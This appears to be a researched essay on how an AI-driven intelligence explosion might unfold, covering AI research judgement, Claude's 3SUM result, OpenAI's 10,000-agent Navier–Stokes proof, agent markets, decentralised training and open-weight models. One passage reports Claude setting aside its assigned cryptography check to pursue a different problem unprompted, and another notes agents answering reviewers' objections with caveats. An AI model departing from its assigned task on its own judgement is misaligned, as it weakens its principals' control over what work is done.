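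That last choice probably explains much of the contrast with the shadow evaluations. An agent that sees a score after every experiment can track whether it is improving. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves whether a bad result meant that the idea was wrong or only that the test was flawed, and whether their answer was good enough. But Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, so some of the contrast may be due to ordinary progress between models. Running a shadow evaluation with Opus 5.5 would help separate the two explanations.

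### The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis

AI's recent successes in mathematics and theoretical computer science also involved problems with checkable answers, though much harder ones. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. After decades of only slight improvements, many computer scientists assumed that no method could be much faster, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

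In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the assumption with a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. They also reduced the time needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from about *n*³ to *n*^2.9995. Even for a billion numbers, the first improvement saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The result matters because it shows that a central assumption was false, and because the same idea gives faster methods for many related problems.

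Claude discovered the key algorithm. An Anthropic employee investigating open problems in cryptography had asked an internal model to check and improve some constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the work, and Claude verified the main results with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

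Claude moved from the task it had been given to a more important one, and it succeeded with an old algebraic identity after the two human authors had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. This took more than calculation, and it looks a lot like research taste. However, we can't tell from one successful session how many others led nowhere.

Claude also had two advantages that are rare in open-ended research. A computer can check every step of a proof, and decades of human work had already shown that refuting the 3SUM hypothesis would be important. Both advantages also applied in July, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reported that the proof fitted in a single tweet.

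### How far this carries over to AI research

Much AI research can be scored by measures such as how well a model predicts text, how fast it runs and how much computing its training takes. If improving these measures is enough to produce much better AI, the feedback loop could advance far even with people choosing the goals. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

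In one respect, AI research may suit this kind of AI better than mathematics does. AIAIAI.FYI's *Research* page noted in November that the mathematician Terence Tao had faulted current AI proofs for lacking understanding. But a company can profit from a training method even if nobody understands why it works, at least until it stops working at a larger scale.

Skill at solving problems has not automatically brought good judgement about which problems to solve. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and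 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. AI reviewers are weak judges of novelty, which is itself a matter of taste, but the gap between correctness and the other marks matches Hall and Myers's finding.

Even a very strong model can misjudge a simpler question. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

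By default, AI's taste in checkable research may improve faster than its taste in other research, widening the gap between them. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators argued that tests with clear scores are easier to build and that developers then train their models to do well on them.

If AI lacks research judgement, people could choose the research directions themselves, much as Anthropic's researchers still do for the most important parts of training. But if choosing directions took 5% of researchers' time before AI and got no faster, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 20 times, far below the 250 times predicted for the superintelligent AI researcher.

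### When more trials can replace better judgement

A researcher with poor judgement can still succeed by trying more ideas. If 10% of a good researcher's ideas work, they need 10 trials on average for one success. An AI whose ideas work half as often needs 20. Whether this is practical depends on how much time and compute each trial takes.

Suppose that a person's time costs $2,000 per trial and the AI's costs $50. The computing costs the same for both:

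| Computing cost per trial | Person's cost per success (10 trials) | AI's cost per success (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $21,000 | $3,000 |
| $1,900 | $39,000 | $39,000 |
| $10,000 | $120,000 | $201,000 |

When experiments are small, the AI with worse judgement is seven times cheaper than the person because its labour costs little. When each trial needs more than $1,900 of computing, the person's better judgement is worth paying for. Cheap labour can therefore make up for poor judgement only when the computing for each trial is also cheap, and it's unclear how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

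This calculation assumes that a success is easy to recognise. Suppose instead that a quick test passes every good idea but also passes one bad idea in ten. On average, out of 100 ideas from the person, 10 good and 9 bad ones pass, so just over half of these are good. Out of 100 from the AI, 5 good and 9.5 bad ones pass, so only about a third are good. The AI therefore needs more follow-up work for each success, as well as twice the trials. A test can also wrongly reject good ideas, and the agents in the shadow evaluations seem to have relied on tests that did.

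Poor taste slows research far more when several choices have to be right together. Suppose a discovery requires three good choices in a row, and a person gets each one right in 10% of trials while an AI does so in 5%. If researchers can test each choice separately, the person needs 30 trials on average and the AI needs 60. If only the final result shows whether all three were right, the person needs 1,000 on average and the AI needs 8,000, so halving the success rate multiplies the work by eight.

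In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, and a separate AI attempted them all. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73, about one in six of the 415, also went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. The experiments that models ranked first matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the first experiment each model wrote down. Because the experiments were so small, a company could run them all and ignore the ranking.

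An AI with poor taste could not make up for it by running many trials if only a full training run can test the decision. If one run takes three months and the company can run only one at a time, 10 trials take two and a half years and 20 take five. More chips would allow several runs at once, but the AI could not use the results of one to plan the others. For decisions like these, it would have to improve its judgement or leave the choice to people.

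## Could many AI agents working together replace the later stages?

A large group of AI agents might do research that no single member could do, just as a company can design an airliner that no employee could design alone. Superintelligence could then arise without any single AI surpassing the best human researcher. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which made this idea much more credible.

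Staged forecasts already assume large numbers of agents, but in *AI 2027* every copy of the superhuman coder codes as well as the best human. On the view discussed here, agents less capable than the best humans could make up the difference through numbers and good organisation.

### One project or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from their 2008 blog debate. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". As quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he meant weeks or hours by "fast" and expected the result to be a system far smarter than anything else around.

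The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead. He imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually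 come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as rivals being unable to copy its work, or quality depending on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought recursivity and the advantage gained from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

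Hanson seems to have been right about small insights. *From AGI to ASI* attributes the steady gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. But the work may not have to be spread across an economy. A company that can run 10,000 copies of its best AI may have a large community of tool builders in its own data centres, as long as the copies don't all think of the same things. An explosion could therefore depend on a large population of agents and still happen inside one company.

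Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether AI progress needs a powerful central mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single rational agent pursuing a goal. He preferred to think of AI systems as services that perform tasks. In the slides for a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". In his account, automating them leads to technology that keeps improving itself, and eventually to services that can do everything people can do and more.

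For example, one service might propose changes to a training algorithm, another might write the code and another might test the result. None would need to understand the whole project. Such a system could produce AI agents, but Drexler, quoted on the reference page *Comprehensive AI Services*, did not consider them a "natural or necessary engine of progress".

Drexler's route skips the superhuman researcher but still begins with automated research. People or the services themselves still have to choose which services to develop next and judge whether the new ones are better. If people do this, their speed limits the whole process. If the services do it, together they do the whole job of an AI researcher.

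### Why a group might outdo its members

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that earlier leaps in intelligence created new social units instead of upgrading individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe could run a system of grain accounts without understanding its effect on the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and they consider the picture of a single mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong".

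Groups have greatly extended what human brains can do, but group living is not enough by itself, since chimpanzees also live in groups and have never invented writing. Primate species that live in larger groups also tend to have larger brains for their size. This counts against a sharp contrast between groups and brains, because individual ability and social organisation seem to have grown together.

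Evans and colleagues also draw on their research into reasoning models. They found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open-weight models, produce something like a debate as they work on a problem, raising different points of view and using each to question and check the others. Encouraging more of this conversation improved the models' accuracy, and models learned to do this when training rewarded only correct answers. This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that superintelligence needs many agents, because a single model produced each debate.

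*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats groups of AI agents as one of four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level AI, to superintelligence. The others are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, and all four could operate at once. The report describes superintelligence as AI that is more capable than large organisations of people. A group of agents might meet that standard even if none of its members did.

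A group of AI agents might be a fully automated corporation, with aims and beliefs that belong to the group and not to any one member. AI groups could have some advantages over human ones. Their members could be copies that share a goal, and they could communicate so quickly that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. Human companies need layers of managers because a human chief executive doesn't have time to do that. Alternatively, the agents could coordinate through prices and auctions, with nobody in charge.

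A group might also improve itself without any change to the underlying model. If its members specialise, the group needs fewer resources for the same work and can use the rest to add members and specialise further. *From AGI to ASI* gives the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow or hunt his own food.

It isn't clear how much AI agents would gain from working together. Today's agents are generalists, and when they specialise, often only their instructions differ. *From AGI to ASI* notes that groups of agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from dividing the work by skill. Whether copies of one model can achieve more than that is an open question. This route also starts with human-level agents, so it could replace at most the stages after human level.

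### A market of restricted agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether market incentives could organise agents without a central planner. On each task, all the agents ran on the same language model, which did not change during the experiment, and differed only in their instructions. Each agent had a condition for when it could act, a fixed bid and a balance of money.

At every step, the agents whose conditions were met entered an auction. The highest bidder acted, collected any reward its action earned and paid its bid to the agent that had acted just before it. Suppose a planning agent bids 3 and acts first. A second agent then bids 5, solves the problem and earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 3 to the system and receives 5 from the second agent, for a profit of 2. The second agent pays 5 and receives 10, for a profit of 5. The planner profits without solving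 the problem itself because it left the problem in a state that another agent was willing to pay for.

Agents also paid rent, so an idle agent eventually went bankrupt. The system replaced bankrupt agents with corrected versions and made slightly altered copies of rich ones. It set each new agent's bid just above the highest competing bid, which guaranteed the new agent at least one chance to act.

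In the mathematics test, each agent could write only about 128 tokens at a time. A population of these agents running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B solved 15.9% of the problems before training. After training, the average across runs was 43.9% and the best run reached 57.0%. The same model working alone without restrictions solved 51.9%, which is better than the trained average but worse than the best run.

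| Task | Market of agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 43.9% on average, 57.0% at best | 51.9% for the same model alone |
| Financial research questions answered | 52.5% on average, 65.0% at best | 45.0% for the same model alone with every tool |
| Scientific research questions answered | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best, for another method of evolving agents |
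| Running a neural network on a chip (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for the same model alone |
| Cost of moving data between computers (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | 930 for an evolutionary coding method |

The market did better on the other tasks, but the auction may not have been the main reason. When Qi and colleagues removed the auction from the financial test, the market's average score fell only from 52.5% to 48.0%. It fell to 26.0% when they removed the corrected versions of failed agents, and to 33.5% when they removed the copies of successful agents. Practice probably helped too, since the market's agents learned from a series of scored tasks, while the single model in the financial test did not. A rival method whose agents also learned from experience scored 50.0%, close to the market's 52.5%.

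These agents were weak only because the researchers restricted them. Their underlying model could attempt the whole task, so the market mostly recovered ability the model already had, and sometimes added a moderate amount. The gains were small on the hardest mathematics problems, where the success rate rose from about 10% to about 20%. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that keeping the model fixed may limit performance on tasks that require new skills.

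They also added a generalist agent with access to every financial tool, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while specialists multiplied. But because the generalist ran on the same model as the other agents, the experiment can't show whether a population of weaker agents could compete with one much better AI, which is the comparison that matters for the later stages. The market also needs a score to assign rewards, and the hardest choices in research have no reliable score.

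### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

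On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem (famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize) and on a few others. The agents ran on an unreleased model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Staff asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't.

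Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model when it became available. After the groups explored different approaches, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas from the others and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check.

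The agents in this group did not organise themselves. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the staff's role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". People also decided which problem should get more agents. This work took far less effort than the proof, and an AI might have been able to do it too.

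The agents also had a good starting point. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to produce infinite speeds by combining an infinite series of simpler solutions. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem, so the agents still had to find a similar construction with a smooth force.

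Judging by OpenAI's figures, the agents seem to have spent most of their effort working separately and occasionally exchanged ideas. The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. On average, each agent sent 270 messages, or about three an hour, and wrote about 48,000 tokens per message. That comes to 13 million tokens per agent, nearly as many as Claude wrote in the single session that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis.

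Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

The proof shows that a large group of agents can produce a result of the highest importance, but not how much the group's size mattered, because OpenAI did not report what one agent or 100 agents achieved on the same problem with the same help. The success of 100 agents on the frictionless problem suggests that the model's quality mattered a great deal. A direct test would be to give the problem to 100 copies of the new model and 10,000 copies of an older one. If the older model succeeded with enough copies, that would be much better evidence that more agents can replace a more capable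 AI.

### Shared errors and coordination costs

Ten thousand copies of a model have the same training, unlike 10,000 people, who have different educations and experiences. If one copy accepts a bad argument, the others probably will too. Kokotajlo and Lifland made a rough allowance for this in their multipliers.

Suppose a company asks *n* agents how promising an idea is and takes the average of their answers. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the average is as accurate as that of

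n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent agents.

| Agents | Equivalent independent agents if ρ = 0.01 | Equivalent independent agents if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 |

If the agents' opinions have a correlation of only 0.1, increasing their number from 100 to 10,000 adds the equivalent of less than one independent opinion. A large group of similar agents is therefore a poor substitute for better research taste.

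Adding agents helps much more when a computer can check the answer, because only one agent has to be right. If each agent has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a proof, a group of 10,000 is almost certain to find one. Shared blind spots can still limit the group. If there is a 50% chance that no copy of the model would ever think of the necessary idea, the group's chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many copies it contains. Companies can reduce shared blind spots by mixing different models or, as OpenAI did, by steering groups towards different approaches.

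A group of agents can also fail to act on correct criticism. In the shadow evaluations, agents answered their AI reviewers' objections with caveats. Evans and colleagues propose giving agents institutions with fixed roles, like judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom. A reviewer with the power to stop a weak project might have improved the papers. But the reviewer would need to recognise which projects are weak, so the group would still need a member with good judgement.

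Coordination takes time as well. Suppose every agent spends 0.1% of its time keeping up with each colleague. A group of 100 then does about as much work as 90 agents that don't need to coordinate, and a group of 500 does about as much as 250. A group of 1,000 gets almost nothing done, because its members spend 99.9% of their time keeping up with one another.

A sensible company would instead divide its agents into teams and pass summaries between them, which is roughly what OpenAI did. Summaries save time, but they can leave out a detail that another team needs. Close contact between agents also has risks. *From AGI to ASI* mentions that a mistaken belief may spread through a group as agents persuade one another, and that a few faulty or hostile agents may mislead the rest. AI agents can read faster than people, so their groups can probably grow larger than human ones before these problems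 outweigh the gains, though how much larger is uncertain.

### Would the first kind of system to arrive be permanent?

Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, argues that it matters a great deal whether AGI or "decentralized collective intelligence" comes first. Decentralized collective intelligence is a network of many intelligent agents that share knowledge and solve problems without central control. Williams thinks that whichever system first becomes dominant will attract resources and shape everyone's incentives until switching is nearly impossible. Williams expects a few powerful systems to compete for control if AGI comes first, and cooperation to become stable if the collective does, so Williams wants governments to delay AGI and fund decentralized research.

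Early leads do sometimes last, but the equations in the paper don't establish that this one would. One of them is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D),

where x is the share of agents that cooperate, P_C is the payoff from cooperating and P_D is the payoff from competing. If the payoffs are fixed at 3 for cooperating and 2 for competing, cooperation spreads to nearly everyone whether it starts with 1% of the agents or 99%. The starting point matters only if the payoffs change with the number of cooperators. For example, cooperating might pay 1 when few others do it and 3 when most do. Williams assumes that early dominance changes the incentives, but the equation doesn't include a rule for how.

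Another formula sets a newcomer's chance of joining the centralised network equal to that network's share of all existing connections. If the network has 60 of 100 connections, it attracts 60% of newcomers on average. If each newcomer adds one connection to the network it joins, the expected share stays at 60%. Under this rule, an early lead tends to last but doesn't grow into a monopoly.

Williams proposed three tests without carrying them out:

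- **Simulations:** start some simulated worlds with AGI and others with a decentralised collective, and see whether the early leader shuts out the alternative.
- **History:** look for similar lock-in among economic institutions, governments and communication networks.
- **Current data:** track where AI researchers, institutions and computing power go, and test whether early infrastructure pulls later development towards centralisation or away from it.

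A simulation could easily reproduce whatever payoffs its designer chose, and historical cases are hard to compare with AI. Current data would be more informative, especially if Williams said in advance what level of concentration would count as irreversible.

The most important recent example also doesn't fit the choice between AGI and a decentralised collective. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked as a collective, but one company owned the model, picked the problems and moved the agents between them. Capable groups of agents can therefore arrive without control of AI becoming any less concentrated.

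### Which stages a group could replace

A group of agents could probably replace the single superhuman AI researcher, but it would still have to do that researcher's work. The feedback loop depends on how much research gets done, whether by one AI or 10,000. By Cotra's definitions, a group that could run AI research without people would reach adequacy in AI research, even if every member were worse than the best human researchers.

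Considering groups of models instead of single models could still matter in practice. A group could reach the superhuman AI researcher milestone before any single model does, and a company that tests its models one at a time might miss this.

Replacing the stage after that with extra workers alone would take far more of them. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, 30 times as many workers make research about three times as fast, while superhuman research taste makes it ten times as fast. If the same relationship between numbers and speed held, matching that tenfold gain would take about 1,250 times as many workers. Errors shared among the workers would raise that number.

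*From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, in a little over five years, running 1,250 times as many agents would cost the same as running today's number does now, although their experiments would cost extra. A large number of agents might therefore replace superhuman research taste in a takeoff that lasts many years, but probably not in one that lasts months.

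The earlier stages are harder to avoid, because someone must first train the models that the agents run on. OpenAI's agents ran on one of the most capable models any company had built, and the agents in the market experiment ran on models that large companies had trained. Each new generation of models makes the same number of agents more useful.

Groups may also help build that next generation. *From AGI to ASI* describes how developers can train a new model on the old model's best work, so that the new one can do alone what used to require searching through many attempts. A group that seemed to make a single superhuman AI researcher unnecessary could therefore help produce one, if its proofs, programs and experiments are good enough to train on.

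## Could an explosion begin outside the leading AI companies?

OpenAI's 10,000 agents ran on one company's model and one company's chips. Outsiders might start an explosion without either, by pooling computers over the internet or building on models that anyone can download. Or the wider economy might be the main driver, as AI takes over ordinary jobs and eventually the design and manufacture of chips.

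### How distant computers train one model

Leading companies train their models in data centres, where thousands of chips exchange data over very fast links. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and uses its own batch of training text to work out how the model's parameters should change. The groups then average their proposed changes, apply the average to every copy, and repeat the process.

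Home internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across many separate computers. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI considered a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The computers would take about eight days to exchange updates once. Training needs about 235,000 of these exchanges, so communication alone would take roughly 5,000 years.

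The main remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy for up to 500 steps and then sends only the total change. The sites average these changes and start the next round from the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 5,000 years fall to 10. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 reduces that to 15 months, and also sending only the largest quarter of the changes reduces it to about four months. Each site can save the changes it leaves out for a later update, and it can keep training while the data travel.

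These savings reduce quality, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimated that using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing about a third of the computing power. If that pattern holds, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as one site to get the same result. The method in *SPICE* (2026) limits the loss by having each site send smaller updates to more of the others.

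Another approach splits the model so that each computer holds only some of its layers and passes its results to the next. Computers too small for the whole model can then take part. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. Contributors joined and left during the run, and none held the complete model. The run was 63% as efficient as training in a data centre.

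*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a much larger model, also with contributors who could join and leave freely, and compressing the updates more than 146-fold. In March 2026, the paper described this as the largest collaborative run of its kind so far. For comparison, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open project that uses chips donated by a foundation to train a model with 535 billion parameters, only 23 billion of which are active at a time.

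| Run | Parameters in use | Training text (tokens) | Approximate computing (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agora* | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1 (company Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| *Covenant-72B* | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Marin, as planned | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last column uses the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, Marin's one donor supplied about five times as much computing as all the contributors to *Covenant-72B* combined.

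Reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining to spread across distant computers. In this later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developers strengthen whatever led to the best ones. Separate computers can produce the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't have to wait for each update. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 computers this way, and producing the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model.

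### How large the pool could grow

At the end of 2025, the largest models from decentralised training, which is done over the internet, had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train leading models such as Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the largest active network was about 300 times smaller than a leading data centre. But the computing used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

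The trend probably won't last that long. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a very large AI data centre. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as before.

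Epoch AI concluded that decentralised training runs could keep growing fast for three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three. The leading companies would still be about 20 times ahead at that point. Epoch AI did not expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade, and its figures seem to support that conclusion.

The leaders' computing power is also highly concentrated. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 550,000 of Nvidia's advanced AI chips in November 2026. Even so, the largest single sites in late 2025 held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. That leaves a huge amount elsewhere, but a volunteer project would have to persuade the owners to give it up.

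Companies can use the same techniques to link their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketched a single 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected companies to build bigger single sites first. One company would still control such a run.

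### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. If such a model were good enough at AI research, outsiders could use it to start the feedback loop without training a model from scratch.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other tests give longer lags:

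| What the test measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Combined benchmarks (Raschka, December 2026) | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months on average |
| Length of coding tasks (Mozilla, September 2026) | 4.4 months |
| Computer security (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| Computer security (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
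| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI, September 2026) | about 7 months |

Epoch AI collects its findings in *Open-weight models*, and the AI Security Institute's are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Open models' lag may depend partly on how easily developers can prepare for a test. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

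All these figures compare publicly available models, so they understate the gap to leading companies' internal models. For example, the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran on an unreleased model.

Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the top model on a widely used index. A small group could therefore download a strong AI researcher but not run thousands of copies of it, and the copies would need even more chips for their experiments.

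### Can followers overtake the leaders?

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considered how a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might compete. It could copy the leaders' methods, train on the outputs of their models, or discover better methods of its own, which is the only one of the three that could put it ahead.

Ho thought the leading companies were more likely to innovate faster. Most of the computing at AI companies goes on experiments, so a company with more computing can test more ideas. Some discoveries also save more computing in larger training runs, which favours the leaders. However, a shortage of computing encourages companies to use it efficiently, and the Chinese company DeepSeek is known for inventing efficient methods.

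Outsiders can copy a leader's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a developer that copies perfectly needs about three months to train a model, and the leader keeps improving during that time. The leaders can also copy others, most easily rivals who publish their models.

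Training on another model's outputs, often called distillation, probably helps more. Ho guessed that it cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, but by less than tenfold. The gains shrink for small models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%. A leader can prevent distillation from its best model by keeping it private.

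According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, open models have repeatedly approached a leading model's scores before a new closed model moved ahead. For instance, when DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, the leading companies had already begun to release reasoning models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that followers can do more than imitate. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reported that the model ranked second on one combined measure and third on another, although Moonshot had far fewer resources than its American rivals. It also argued that distillation could explain only a small part of the model's strength. If so, Moonshot could keep improving its models without new ones from its rivals to distill. But it is still far from overtaking the leaders, particularly on private tests.

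An intelligence explosion would make a lag of a few months much more important. Suppose a follower always needs four months to match the leader. If the leader speeds up fivefold, that lag equals 20 months of progress at the old pace. In the 2025 takeoff forecast, the median gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher was also about four months, so the follower would get its first superhuman coder about when the leader got its first superhuman AI researcher. Ho expected AI's help with research to widen the gap even if the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's stayed the same, because leaders can run more copies of better AI.

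An explosion is therefore more likely to begin at a leading company, with two main exceptions. If the leaders paused and others didn't, followers could catch up with the last public models, but would then need their own discoveries to go further. If Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like method could train a human-level system on one gaming graphics card, an outsider who found that method would not need a data centre.

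### Three loops and three kinds of explosion

An explosion could also begin in industry. Besides the software loop, Davidson and colleagues describe two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories.

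| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

These numbers are very rough estimates. The chances apply once AI has automated the work in question, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The gains are in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with how well the software uses it.

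The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots and chip factories, is the most likely to keep accelerating. If robots can build everything that goes into both, twice as many robots can build twice as much. That is enough to reach the threshold for sustained growth, and any improvement in the robots' design pushes the loop above it. Scarce raw materials could pull the loop back below the threshold, but in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

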